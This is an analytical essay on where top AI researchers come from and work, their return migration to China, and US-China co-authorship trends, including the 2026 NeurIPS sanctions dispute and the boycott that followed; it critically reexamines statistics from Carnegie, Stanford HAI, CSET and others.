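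Chinese graduates made up 38% of authors working in the United States in 2022, according to KrASIA, which cites MacroPolo's parent institute. Adding 4 points gives about 42% for 2025. But the US share of all authors fell from 46% in 2022 to 34% in 2025, so Chinese graduates working there went from about 18% of all authors (38% of 46%) to about 14% (42% of 34%).

They fell from nearly four in ten to one in four of all Chinese graduates in the sample. The fall was steeper if *The Economist* is right that the 2025 share was 35% rather than 42%.

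Their absolute number probably rose, since the conference more than doubled in size. So American laboratories have more Chinese researchers than before, and a larger share of their staff is Chinese, but a Chinese graduate is less likely than before to work in one.

### Stocks that look like moves

The 30 to 1 ratio compares the number of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States with the number of American-origin researchers in China, but *The Straits Times* and IANS both treated it as a count of moves. IANS wrote that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, only one "made the reverse move" in 2025.

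*美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary of an article by Ma on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the full sample at 10,280 researchers. If about 14% of them were Chinese graduates in America, that is roughly 1,450 people, and American graduates in China, at a thirtieth of that number, would total about 50. Anyone with an American first degree counts as American in origin, so some of the 50 are probably Chinese citizens who went to college in the United States and then returned home. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of how many foreigners China attracts.

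The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, and the Carnegie Endowment presents the change as a sign that the flow has become less one-sided. The 2022 sample was much smaller, though. If it was about the size of the 2019 sample, the "1" represented two or three people, and one more person would have changed the ratio a great deal.

Ma and Yang also report that the United States "saw a net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and that China had a net loss of 1,729. Each figure is almost certainly the number of researchers who work in the country minus the number who took a first degree there, whenever they moved, rather than the year's arrivals minus its departures. Of the 10,280 researchers, 34.2% work in the United States and about 13% come from there, a difference of about 2,180 people. The same subtraction for China gives a loss of about 1,690. Both results match the published figures within rounding.

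None of this makes the Carnegie study wrong about who works where, but it can't show how many people moved last year or whether fewer are moving now, because that requires data on flows.

### The 89% fall

The best-known figure on the movement of AI researchers comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, published by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The report lists among its main findings an 89% drop since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers "moving to the United States", with an 80% drop in the last year alone. This seems hard to reconcile with Carnegie's description of the United States as still a magnet for the world's researchers.

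The chapter measures *net flow*, meaning arrivals minus departures, although "moving to" suggests a count of arrivals. The American net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was down to 26.0 in 2025, when the United States was still gaining slightly more people than it lost. The 89% fall is probably in net flow, because Lynch (2026) places the figure next to what appears to be the net flow chart in *Inside the AI Index*, Stanford HAI's own summary.

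A net figure can fall a long way without much change in arrivals. If 500 people arrive and 200 leave, the net flow is 300. If arrivals then fall 10% to 450 and departures rise to 420, the net flow falls 90% to 30. Stanford HAI instead shows departures falling along with arrivals, so for the net flow to fall, arrivals must have dropped by more people than departures did. Arrivals, or at least the arrivals that the data record, have therefore declined, but the 89% figure doesn't measure by how much.

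The data come from Zeki, a company that tracks 658,000 AI authors and inventors through public career profiles. People often update these late, and Zeki assumes that they still hold their latest job if the profile gives no end date for it. A researcher who moved to California in mid-2025 but hadn't yet updated their profile would not count as an arrival. Late updates would make the most recent arrivals and departures both look low, which is the pattern the report describes. Stanford HAI takes this pattern to mean that researchers increasingly stay within their own country or region. That may well be true, but the 80% fall in a single year deserves less trust than the longer decline.

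Zeki's data, which cover 21 countries, also leave out China, so a professor who leaves Stanford for Tsinghua may drop out of the records. India matters most to the American figure. Stanford HAI describes the flows of the United States and India as near mirror images, because the United States has been the main destination for Indian AI researchers. India's net loss had shrunk to 16.9 by 2025. Consistent with this, the Carnegie study found that a smaller share of Indian researchers worked in the United States in 2025 than in 2022.

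Both findings can therefore be right. The Carnegie study counts people in the United States, including those who arrived decades ago, and finds that many of them are Chinese. Zeki counts recent moves, mostly by people from countries other than China, and finds fewer of them. A large workforce also changes slowly. Zeki lists 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States. If its flow figures are monthly, as their 12-month averaging suggests, even the 2022 peak added fewer than 4,000 people a year, or under 2% of that total. The net flow could stay at zero for years before the American workforce looked very different.

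The decline gives some support to the view that AI research is splitting up, since it suggests that people move between countries less than they used to. But it can't show a split between the United States and China, because the data leave out one of the two. The rise in Chinese retention from 57% to 69% is better evidence of that split, though retention can rise because home has become more attractive as well as because opportunities abroad have shrunk.

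### Who works in the frontier laboratories

Frontier AI companies don't publish the origins of their staff, so outsiders rely on leaks and lists of credits. When Meta set up its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, half of its researchers were from China, according to a leaked list reported by The Economist. That fits with the 11 researchers Mark Zuckerberg named, seven of whom were born in China. But Meta was building a small team of top researchers, which may not resemble the rest of the company or the industry.

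*The Economist* looked up 483 people whom OpenAI credited as contributors to GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. This is much lower than the 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions who took their first degree in China, even though counting any degree is a looser test. But OpenAI's list also includes staff in marketing, design and management, who are probably less likely to have studied in China, so the 15% is best read as a minimum for its researchers. If half of the people listed were researchers, and they included all 72 or so people with Chinese degrees, the share among researchers would be 30%, though the true split could be quite different.

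In April 2026 OpenAI presented a new image model in a live broadcast. Social media users remarked that at least half of the young Asian researchers around Sam Altman were ethnic Chinese, 凤凰网 reports. This evidence is weaker still, because viewers were guessing at ancestry from people's faces and some of those researchers may have grown up in California.

There is good reason to think that Chinese graduates make up a substantial part of the research staff at some leading American companies, but there is no good estimate of their share. The difference between 15% and 50% matters to anyone who wants to restrict these researchers, because it determines whether a company would lose a few people or half of its best team.

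### How far to trust the measures

Counts of AI researchers vary widely depending on who is included. Digital Science, a data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. Zeki's figure for the United States is almost 16 times Digital Science's because it includes anyone who has contributed to AI research, datasets or new models. Neither figure is a mistake, but comparing one company's count for China with the other's for the United States could make either country look far ahead.

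The results also depend on how narrowly "elite" is defined. MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers were about 25% of all authors with accepted papers at the 2018 conference, but only 9% (10 of 113) of those whose papers the organizers picked for a talk. According to MacroPolo, the United States was still "far and away" the leading workplace for the top 2% of researchers in 2022, when its lead among the top 20% was already shrinking. China has probably narrowed the gap at the very top since then. It had 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021, by Stanford HAI's count, and a team from the Chinese company Alibaba led one of the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025. But the Carnegie headline describes everyone who wrote some 5,800 papers, and most of these researchers will never do anything as influential as ResNet.

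Many of these people are also early in their careers. Using Digital Science data, The Economist reports that 47% of China's active AI researchers are students, compared with about 30% in the West. MacroPolo's 2019 analysis recorded where authors "study or work today". If the later studies treat doctoral students the same way, a 24-year-old at Tsinghua counts as someone China has retained, even if they take a job in California two years later. A country with younger researchers will then seem to keep more of them. This can't explain the whole rise in Chinese retention unless the share of students has also grown a lot, but it makes the 69% figure less reliable.

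First degrees show where researchers started out, but they are a poor guide to the loyalties and plans that many readers of these studies want to know about. A Tsinghua graduate who became an American citizen in 2005 still counts as Chinese in origin.

The most serious gap is the work that companies do not publish. Of the 95 notable AI models the research group Epoch AI recorded for 2025, 87 came from industry and only one from a university, according to Stanford HAI. The United States produced 50 of them and China 30, although China has more NeurIPS authors. The Economist notes that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that Chinese companies are more open about their models, while America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. Conference authors are therefore a better sample of Chinese talent than of American talent.

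A fairly small number of researchers who don't publish could change which country is ahead. Applying the Carnegie shares to all 25,677 authors gives China a lead of about 1,640 people. The two countries would be level if American companies employed 1,640 more non-publishing researchers of this standard than Chinese companies do. That seems quite possible, since OpenAI alone credited 483 people on one model. The finding about origin is much harder to overturn, because China's lead there is more than 11,000 authors and some of the San Francisco researchers who no longer publish also took their first degree in China.

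## Researchers who return to China and what they take with them

Finding out how many of the Chinese graduates in American laboratories later go home requires following the same people over time, rather than just counting where researchers work. Sheehan and Zhuang did this for the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample of NeurIPS authors who had taken a first degree in China and were then doing research at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three were in other countries.

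Most of the 87 seem settled. Forty-one work for American companies, more than half of them at Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA or Tesla, and 40 are professors at American universities. The other six are finishing doctorates or working as postdocs.

The group lost ten people in six years, or less than 2% a year. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, about 90% of the Chinese students who came to the United States for a doctorate used to stay long term. This group therefore stayed at roughly the old rate, even though other studies recorded a sharp rise in departures among Chinese-origin scientists in general.

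With a sample of only 100, the true share of returnees could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%, even if these researchers were typical. The sample also leaves out anyone who had already gone home by 2019, and anyone who arrived later and faced stricter visa rules from the start. The Economist's analysis of NeurIPS authors suggests that this omission matters. In 2019, only 12% of Chinese AI researchers with graduate degrees from abroad had gone back, but that share had grown by 2025, according to AI Domain News' *The Great AI Return* (2026).

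### Yang Zhilin and the other nine

Of the ten who went to Chinese institutions, two founded startups, two took leadership roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. Three of the 87 who stayed also founded startups. That is a lower rate, but with only five founders in all, the difference could easily be due to chance.

One of the two returnees who founded startups is Yang Zhilin, who earned a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua University in 2015 and then a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University. At Carnegie Mellon he was the lead author of widely cited papers, and he also worked at Facebook's AI laboratory and at Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups. Apple wanted to hire him too. According to 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg article, Yang's doctoral supervisor told an Apple executive that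 Yang was going back to China, and the executive replied that Yang could work in Apple's Beijing office.

Yang instead founded Moonshot AI in 2023. In the summer of 2026, investors valued it at $35 billion, and it has since applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. Moonshot's Kimi models are open-weight, so American companies can download them even though Yang left the United States, and many American startups now build on them.

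The Apple offer also shows a weakness in the follow-up study. Sheehan and Zhuang report which institutions people work for, so they might count a researcher who moved home to an American company's Beijing office as having stayed in the United States.

It is hard to say how much of Moonshot's success came from Yang's years in America. Anyone in China could read his papers, but he also returned with contacts and experience of how American laboratories work. He was already able enough to get into Tsinghua before he left. If the United States had refused him a visa in 2015, Moonshot might never have existed, or Yang might have founded it anyway after earning a doctorate in Beijing.

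### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart started instead with people who had already done important work for a Chinese company. In June 2026 they published a study for the Hoover Institution and Stanford HAI on the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. It updated their 2025 study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, which had covered the first five papers. For that study they looked up each author in OpenAlex, a free catalog of research, and reconstructed careers from the institutions it listed.

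Of the 271 authors in the update with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had been affiliated with a U.S. institution at some point. They were the most cited in the group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most are now in China. Among all authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them also returned to China.

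In their 2025 study, Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has a retention problem: "American institutions train researchers who leave." News coverage gave the same impression. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of reverse brain drain in China's AI sector* repeated the study's description of these careers as a "strategic knowledge transfer" to China.

### Why 10% and 70% can both be right

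The 70.3% who ended up in China come from a sample made up entirely of people who had written a paper for a Chinese company. That sample leaves out most people who stayed in California to work for companies such as Google, so the 70.3% is not a rate of return and does not contradict the 10% who returned in the Carnegie follow-up.

Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States. Some go home, and a Chinese company with 100 employees hires 30 of them.

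| | If one in ten returns | If one in two returns |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese researchers in the United States | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Return to China | 100 | 500 |
| Returnees hired by the company | 30 | 30 |
| Company employees who never left China | 70 | 70 |
| Share of employees with American experience | 30% | 30% |
| Share of those employees now in China | 100% | 100% |

The company looks the same in both columns, although five times as many people went home in the second. Someone who studied only its employees would find that everyone with American experience had returned, and could not see the 900 people who stayed in the first column or the 500 who stayed in the second. Statisticians call this *selection on the outcome*, because returning to China is largely what puts a person in the sample. At DeepSeek, the actual share who returned is below 100%, perhaps because some contributors were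 interns who later went abroad.

The Carnegie follow-up has the opposite limitation. It starts with people in the United States, so it can estimate how many left but not how much Chinese companies depend on returnees. Even a tenth of a large diaspora could fill the senior ranks of several laboratories.

#### Namesakes in the DeepSeek data

Zegart and Johnston also seem to have some of the DeepSeek researchers' careers wrong. They list Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, but he took both his degrees at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based. They name Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang as examples of people who went to America and stayed there, but both are credited on all five DeepSeek papers in the study. They also list Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the authors' current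 American employers.

The most likely explanation is that different people share a name. OpenAlex uses software to assign papers to authors. Many different Chinese names are spelled the same in Latin letters, so the software can easily treat a DeepSeek engineer and a medical researcher in Boston as one person. The 2025 study doesn't discuss this problem.

Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers in the update, and they must be the same 31 who had appeared on all of the first five. In 2025, 14 of them had no foreign affiliation on record, but a year later only ten had none. Four of DeepSeek's most regular authors might have taken posts abroad in the meantime, but here too it is more likely that the catalog changed.

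If many profiles combine the papers of different people with the same name, then probably more than 53.5% of the authors never left China and fewer than 80 have worked in the United States. Merging would also partly explain the high citation counts of those 80, because a merged profile has more citations and is more likely to include an American address. Other errors have the opposite effect. Someone who took a master's degree abroad without publishing anything would be counted as never having left China.

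Another 85 authors have no known affiliations. The share who never left China would rise to 65% if all of them have always worked there, and fall to 41% if none have. A large part of DeepSeek's staff, probably more than half, appears to have trained and worked only in China.

### How often software developers go home

A much larger study avoids the selection problem by following people from the time they leave. For *Catch-Up and Come Home*, Varga, Kollányi and Wachs (2026) collected locations from public profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can list where they live. They did this in ten rounds between 2012 and 2026 and found 277,502 developers who had appeared in more than one country. They treated the first country in which a developer appeared as home, and counted a return if the developer later reappeared there.

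Of the developers who moved abroad, 8.8% had returned within five years. The rate was 16% for Spain, 6.9% for China, 4.6% for India and under 1% for Tunisia. China's rate is not far from the 10% in the Carnegie follow-up, but the two groups are quite different. Most of these developers aren't AI researchers, and they moved to many countries besides the United States.

The true rates are probably higher. A developer who moves home without updating their profile still appears to be abroad. Someone who emigrated before first appearing in the data is assigned the wrong home country, so their return looks like a first departure. Varga and colleagues cite an earlier study of employment records in which 38% of skilled migrants returned within a decade. That study covered many occupations and counted people differently, but the gap is too large to treat 8.8% as the rate at which skilled people return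 home.

The data are more useful for explaining who returns. Economists have long expected migrants to go home as incomes there catch up with incomes abroad. Varga and colleagues measured this catch-up as

*convergence = ln(home income ÷ host income) now − ln(home income ÷ host income) at departure*

where income is GDP per person, adjusted for prices. If income in China is 30% of the American level when a developer leaves and 36% ten years later, convergence is ln(0.36 ÷ 0.30), or about 0.18.

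Varga and colleagues found that developers who had moved abroad were more likely to return if their home economy had caught up more since they left. Each 0.1 of convergence raised the yearly rate of return by about 3%. The study compared developers who had taken the same route in different years, such as two people who had both moved from India to the United States, to remove the effect of anything permanent about the route, including distance and culture. A simple comparison between countries would wrongly suggest that fast growth goes with fewer returns, because India has been catching up with the United States quickly but few Indian developers go home.

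The International Monetary Fund expects income per person to grow 4.2% a year in China and 1.6% in the countries where Chinese developers live. By 2035, this would add 0.21 of income convergence and raise China's rate of return by 6.8%, from about 18 to about 19 in every 1,000 developers abroad each year. Uncertainty in the estimated effect alone puts the increase anywhere from roughly 3% to 11%, and the growth forecast could also be wrong. India's rate would rise by 11.9% because its economy is growing faster.

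On this evidence, ordinary economic growth won't bring Chinese developers home in large numbers. AI researchers may behave differently, because Chinese AI has caught up much faster than China's GDP per person. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that five or ten years ago China had few places to work at the forefront of AI, and now it has several.

Varga and colleagues also conclude that growth at home brings back more people than special programs for returnees do. They may be right, but they didn't test any such programs. They examined only host countries' policies for integrating immigrants, which made no difference to return migration.

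### The returns that make the news

Press reports make the movement seem much larger. The South China Morning Post's July list, *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026), included a Nobel Prize winner and the creator of the first app for identifying plants. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counted more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists who had left American posts for China that year. One of them, the semiconductor specialist Chen Ye, went to Zhejiang University.

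Some of these moves may turn out to be important, but they cover all of science, not just AI, and a list of people who left doesn't show how many comparable people stayed. A dozen departures would be a large loss from a group of 100 prominent scientists but hardly noticeable in a group of 5,000.

Official totals also don't show how many researchers return to China. 凤凰网 quotes China's education ministry as saying that 570,600 students went abroad in 2025 and 535,600 came home after finishing their studies. The second figure is 94% of the first, but this isn't a return rate, because most of the people who came home in 2025 had left in earlier years. The totals also cover every subject and every country, and going home after a degree is different from leaving a research job.

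More Chinese scientists are returning to China than in the past. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* counts 31 who went back in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. In all, nearly 10,000 returned, more than half of them from the United States. Some of the increase must reflect the growing number of Chinese scientists abroad, so each one's chance of returning grew less than the total did.

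Many job changes in Chinese AI don't cross a border, so they are not evidence of return migration. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's large internet companies in the year to November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Nearly 70 specialists left Seed, the group that builds ByteDance's AI models, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. One of the 30, Feng Jiashi, now leads Tencent's work on models that handle images as well as text. Chinese companies compete hard for experienced people, and pay for the most sought-after reached 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year.

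Researchers often give personal reasons for returning. One lived apart from his wife while studying at MIT and later joined Zhipu, a Chinese AI company. He said on a podcast that he had gone back for her. Local governments also offer money, and Shenzhen gives qualifying founders up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000). A grant of that size might help someone start a small company, but it is unlikely to draw a researcher away from a well-paid job at Google.

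### How much China still needs returnees

Returnees may matter far more than you would expect from their number. Stanford SCCEI reports that between 2003 and 2022, the most productive Chinese scientists in the United States became about three percentage points more likely to go back than the less productive ones. Returnees also help the people they work with in China, and one of the ten returnees in the Carnegie follow-up built a company worth $35 billion.

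The last of these arguments is the weakest, because Yang is famous for having succeeded. Most people who start a company, whether back home or in California, don't build another Moonshot or Google. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* also argues that the American loss is less clear-cut than people usually assume, even when highly acclaimed scientists leave.

The other reading is that China no longer needs returnees because it trains enough researchers at home. DeepSeek is the usual example, and the Carnegie figures support this reading. In the 2019 sample, 37% of researchers with a Chinese first degree worked in China and 56% in the United States. If a tenth of those in the United States had returned and nobody else had moved, the share in China would have risen to about 43%. Among 2025 authors, it was 69%. Most of the rise must therefore have come from newer researchers,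 who either never left or went abroad only to study. They also account for most of the growth in China's share of leading researchers.

The shift toward researchers training and working entirely in China matters more to the idea of a national race than the well-known returns. While China's best researchers trained and worked in the United States, American visa officers and employers had some influence over what they did next, but they have none over someone who goes straight from Tsinghua to a company in Hangzhou.

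Still, DeepSeek has some returnees, so it doesn't prove that a Chinese laboratory could reach the frontier without them. The two readings also conflict less than they seem to. Five of the ten returnees in the Carnegie follow-up became professors at leading Chinese universities. A student who earns a doctorate under one of them and then joins DeepSeek will count as never having left China, though much of what that student knows about research may have come from an American laboratory.

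## Joint papers and citations between the United States and China

Chinese researchers who return home often stay in touch with the people they worked with in the United States, and sometimes keep writing papers with them. In 2021, 9,660 AI papers had authors in both countries, five times as many as in 2010, according to Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022). The United States and Britain, the pair with the second most joint papers, had 3,560.

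MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, counts 64,325 joint US-China AI papers from 2010 to 2021. For the same years, CSET counts 460,609 AI papers with an author at an American institution. If MERICS and CSET define AI in roughly the same way, about one in seven of those American papers had a co-author in China.

The 2021 figure was slightly below the 2019 peak. Raymond Perrault, who helps run the index behind Stanford HAI's figures, said at the time that the dip could come from late data, a temporary disruption or a more fundamental change. Joint work between most other countries had also dipped, which suggests a general cause, such as the pandemic, more than a dispute between the United States and China.

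### Why the counts mislead

Counts of AI papers, like counts of AI researchers, depend on what a database includes. CSET's collection has 3.15 million papers from 2010 to 2021, while a search of the OpenAlex catalog found fewer than two million over a period almost three times as long.

Affiliations can also distort the counts, because these studies assign a paper to countries by the institutions its authors list. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) notes a growing number of NeurIPS authors with two affiliations, often a university and a company. If the two are in different countries, a paper with a single author can count as international.

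The number of joint papers also depends on where researchers move. If two Tsinghua graduates write a paper together at Stanford, it counts as American. If one of them then takes a job in Shanghai, their next paper together counts as US-Chinese. Return migration can therefore raise the number of joint papers, and a drop in Chinese students going to America could lower it years later, even if researchers are as willing to work together as before.

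The largest problem with interpreting counts of joint papers is that the United States and China publish more AI research than anyone else, so their researchers would write many papers together even if they chose foreign partners at random. To judge whether the two countries are close, one has to compare the count with the number expected by chance.

### Comparing real ties with random ones

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, calculated such an expected number for every pair of countries and used France to show why it is needed. In 2021, Italian researchers wrote 198 AI papers with French colleagues, and Tunisian researchers wrote 52. But Italy had 3,630 international collaborations that year and Tunisia had 352. France accounted for about 5% of Italy's and 15% of Tunisia's, so it mattered far more to Tunisia.

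If France took part in 6% of every country's collaborations (an invented figure), Italy would have about 218 papers with France and Tunisia about 21. Italy's real total is a little below its estimate, and Tunisia's is more than twice its estimate.

The actual method is more elaborate:

1. Gallo and colleagues took 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 from OpenAlex, with their authors' institutions. They added 1.2 million papers from other fields that cite them.
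2. For each year they built a network in which the points are countries and each link carries the number of papers that two countries wrote together. A second network did the same for citations, which they treat as exchanges of knowledge.
3. They then generated 500 random networks for each year. On average, every country keeps its real number of partner countries and its real total of joint papers or citations, but who works with whom is otherwise left to chance.
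4. The average across the random networks is the expected number for each pair. The score for a pair is

*z = (real number − expected number) ÷ standard deviation of the random numbers*

The score is positive when two countries work together more than their totals would predict and negative when they work together less.

The data come from the same catalog as the DeepSeek career histories, which were unreliable because the software confused people who shared a name. Those errors matter less here because the method uses only the addresses on each paper, so confusing two engineers in Hangzhou would not change the result.

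By this measure, the United States and China have worked together and cited each other less than expected, and both shortfalls have grown since 2000. The raw numbers rose throughout, but the expected numbers rose faster. Since 2008, no other pair of countries has written more AI papers together or cited each other more.

In these random networks, the standard deviation for two very active countries is about as large as the expected number of joint papers, so their score can hardly fall below −1, even if they write nothing together. A negative score is therefore best read as a proportion, so −0.3 means roughly 30% fewer papers than expected. The score alone can't show that the shortfall is more than chance. Better evidence comes from a second version of the test, in which Gallo and colleagues removed much of the random variation and found that the gap stood out more clearly.

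#### Large countries drift apart in general

It is uncertain whether politics caused the shortfall. Gallo and colleagues write that the two countries are "holding back", but they also found that most pairs of leading AI countries have drifted apart in the same sense. Within Europe, the biggest producers, such as Britain, Germany, France and Italy, all moved away from each other and toward smaller neighbors, even though they are not political rivals in the way the United States and China are.

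The American-Chinese gap may have widened partly because smaller countries look for partners in large ones as they take up AI research. The method holds each country's total fixed, so a larger share for small partners leaves less for big ones. This would also explain why the gap was already widening in the early 2000s, long before US officials worried about Chinese AI. It can't apply to every pair of large countries, though, because Britain and Germany both grew closer to the United States.

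### The countries in between

Gallo and colleagues sorted the 30 most productive countries by whether they had grown closer to the United States or to China between 2000 and 2021.

| Trend | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | Britain, Germany |
| Closer to both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
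| Closer to China, no clear trend with the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |

A country's position can be quite different from its trend. India has moved away from the United States, but its researchers still write more papers with American colleagues than expected. Between 2017 and 2021, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with only 17, most of them neighbors or longtime partners such as Pakistan. The groups also don't match military alignments, since Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defense but have both moved toward China in AI research.

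The countries that grew closer to both the United States and China matter most to the idea of a split, because ideas can travel through them even if Americans and Chinese stop working together directly. But the finding that some countries grew closer to both is the least secure in the study. When Gallo and colleagues built their random networks in a third way, by repeatedly swapping partners between pairs of real links, no country was growing closer to both. France, Israel and the Netherlands were growing closer to only one, and Canada, Italy and Japan to neither.

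Gallo and colleagues have a good technical reason to prefer their main method to randomizing the network by swapping links. Nobody knows how many swaps are enough, and links as heavy as those between large countries are hardly ever swapped. All three versions show the United States and China moving apart, and Britain and Germany moving toward the United States. The evidence is not strong enough to support a policy that relies on France or Japan as a bridge.

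### When the split began

The collaboration data in that study end in 2021, before ChatGPT and before most of the American controls on advanced chips. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further, with 1.4 million papers published between 2000 and 2025 and listed in Web of Science, a database of academic journals and conferences. They divide the period into four phases:

- a network led by the West, from 2000 to 2009
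- the rise of China as a second center, from 2010 to 2016
- peak collaboration despite political strain, from 2017 to 2021
- "strategic bifurcation", from 2022 to 2025

The two studies date the start of the split differently, mostly because they measure different things. In one, the countries drift apart from about 2000, while in the other they are closest around 2019. The amount of joint work can reach a record while falling further below what would be expected of two fast-growing countries. The databases do conflict on when joint work peaked. Stanford HAI and Zhang and colleagues both put the peak in 2019, but in OpenAlex the number was still rising in 2021.

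Marina Zhang, who led the study, told The Wire China that joint papers have made up a shrinking share of publications in recent years. As with the American share of NeurIPS authors, the share can shrink even if the number of joint papers doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the new pattern increasingly to political intervention and industrial policy. The timing fits this explanation, but China also had many more good researchers in 2025 than in 2010, so researchers in Beijing have less reason to look abroad for co-authors. In 2025, authors in China led 40% of the articles published by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body in New York. That was double the 2020 level, according to The Wire China.

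Researchers describe political pressure. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people now worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university, who asked not to be named, is careful about contact with Chinese colleagues although all of his research is public. Ren also said that he sees "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. He offered this only as a personal observation, and it is hard to reconcile with the nearly 10,000 joint papers in 2021 unless a great deal has changed since.

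### How much the diaspora contributes

If migration creates ties, researchers from abroad should work with foreign colleagues more than Americans do. CSET tested this on 217 leading AI researchers at American institutions between 2010 and 2021, whom it chose by paper count, citation count, and a combination of the two. At least 152 of them were born or educated abroad, 50 of those in China. These 152 had an average international collaboration rate of at least 50%, compared with under 38% for the others.

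CSET also found that 40% of the researchers from abroad worked most often with people in their country of origin. This is weaker evidence of diaspora ties for researchers from China than for others, because leading American researchers of every background worked with colleagues in China more than with those in any other foreign country. Researchers from China might work mostly with people there for the same reasons as other American researchers.

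The effect on the 40%, or about 61 people, could be large. If China was the main partner of all 50 researchers of Chinese origin, only 11 of the other 102 worked mostly with their own country of origin. CSET does report that researchers were generally more likely to work with a country if they came from it, so the ties are probably real, but their strength is harder to judge. A fairer test would compare how often researchers from China, India and the United States, ideally in the same university departments, write papers with colleagues in China.

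Most of the researchers from abroad were over 45 and had probably arrived before 2010, when going back and forth was easier. Younger researchers may have fewer such ties or be more cautious about using them.

#### Whether joint papers are better

Some researchers argue that these ties improve the science. Gallo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by AlShebli, Memon, Evans and Rahwan whose title gives its conclusion: *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*. Studies of this kind usually measure impact by citations.

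Joint papers could receive more citations even if collaboration doesn't improve them. They can draw readers from two large research communities, and each author brings colleagues who are likely to cite the work. Successful researchers also find it easier to attract partners abroad, so joint papers may come from stronger teams.

CSET's figures give a little evidence against that last explanation, at least in its simplest form. If success led to foreign partners, the most successful American researchers should collaborate internationally more often than others. Their rate of international collaboration was 45 to 49%, depending on how CSET defined success, compared with 48% for American AI papers in general. But these rates cover all foreign partners, so the teams that work with China could still be unusual.

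Separating the causes would require comparing papers by the same people with and without a partner in the other country, or finding cases where something unrelated to the quality of their work forced them to stop collaborating. Even then, a benefit to science would not settle the argument about a race, because a joint paper might help both countries but help one of them more.

### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

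In spring 2026, a mistake at NeurIPS came close to cutting many of these ties at once. The American foundation that runs the conference must obey US sanctions. On March 23 it published a handbook for authors that linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains that the tool covers far more restrictions than the conference has to follow.

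The rule as written barred dozens of Chinese organizations from submitting papers. One was Huawei, which had sponsored earlier conferences, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US sanctioned entities*. Another was Megvii, which two of the ResNet authors joined after leaving Microsoft. The Wire China reports that the rule would also have shut out these organizations' collaborators, so an American professor who wrote a paper with someone at Huawei could not have presented it.

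The China Computer Federation, a professional society, responded on March 25 by asking Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and to stop reviewing for it, according to Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!*. The federation threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences and journals if the conference didn't back down. The call to stop reviewing was a serious threat because the 2025 conference needed 21,921 technical reviewers for its 21,575 submissions (NeurIPS, 2025), and a large share of the people qualified to review them are in China.

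Researchers elsewhere also objected. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore who had no link to any listed organization, announced on March 26 that she would not review for the conference. Others suggested moving the foundation out of the United States.

The organizers gave way on March 27. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers and apologized for the alarm. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only people and organizations on one list, the Specially Designated Nationals, and anyone affiliated with them. Companies that appear only on other American lists can submit papers as before. (Even the corrected version puts the sanctions office in the State Department.)

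#### The boycott after the apology

Also on March 27, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, announced its own penalties. It published a commentary accusing the conference of "political sycophancy" (quoted in The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*, 2026). CAST kept the penalties in place after the apology.

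According to CAST's *Statement* (2026), the association stopped paying for travel to NeurIPS, and researchers could no longer list this year's NeurIPS papers among their main achievements when applying for CAST's own projects. CAST would still recognize the influence of such papers if a Chinese academic society had evaluated them, and the statement does not forbid anyone to submit papers. Press reports made the penalties sound harsher than they were. The Star, for example, wrote that CAST would no longer recognize NeurIPS papers from 2026.

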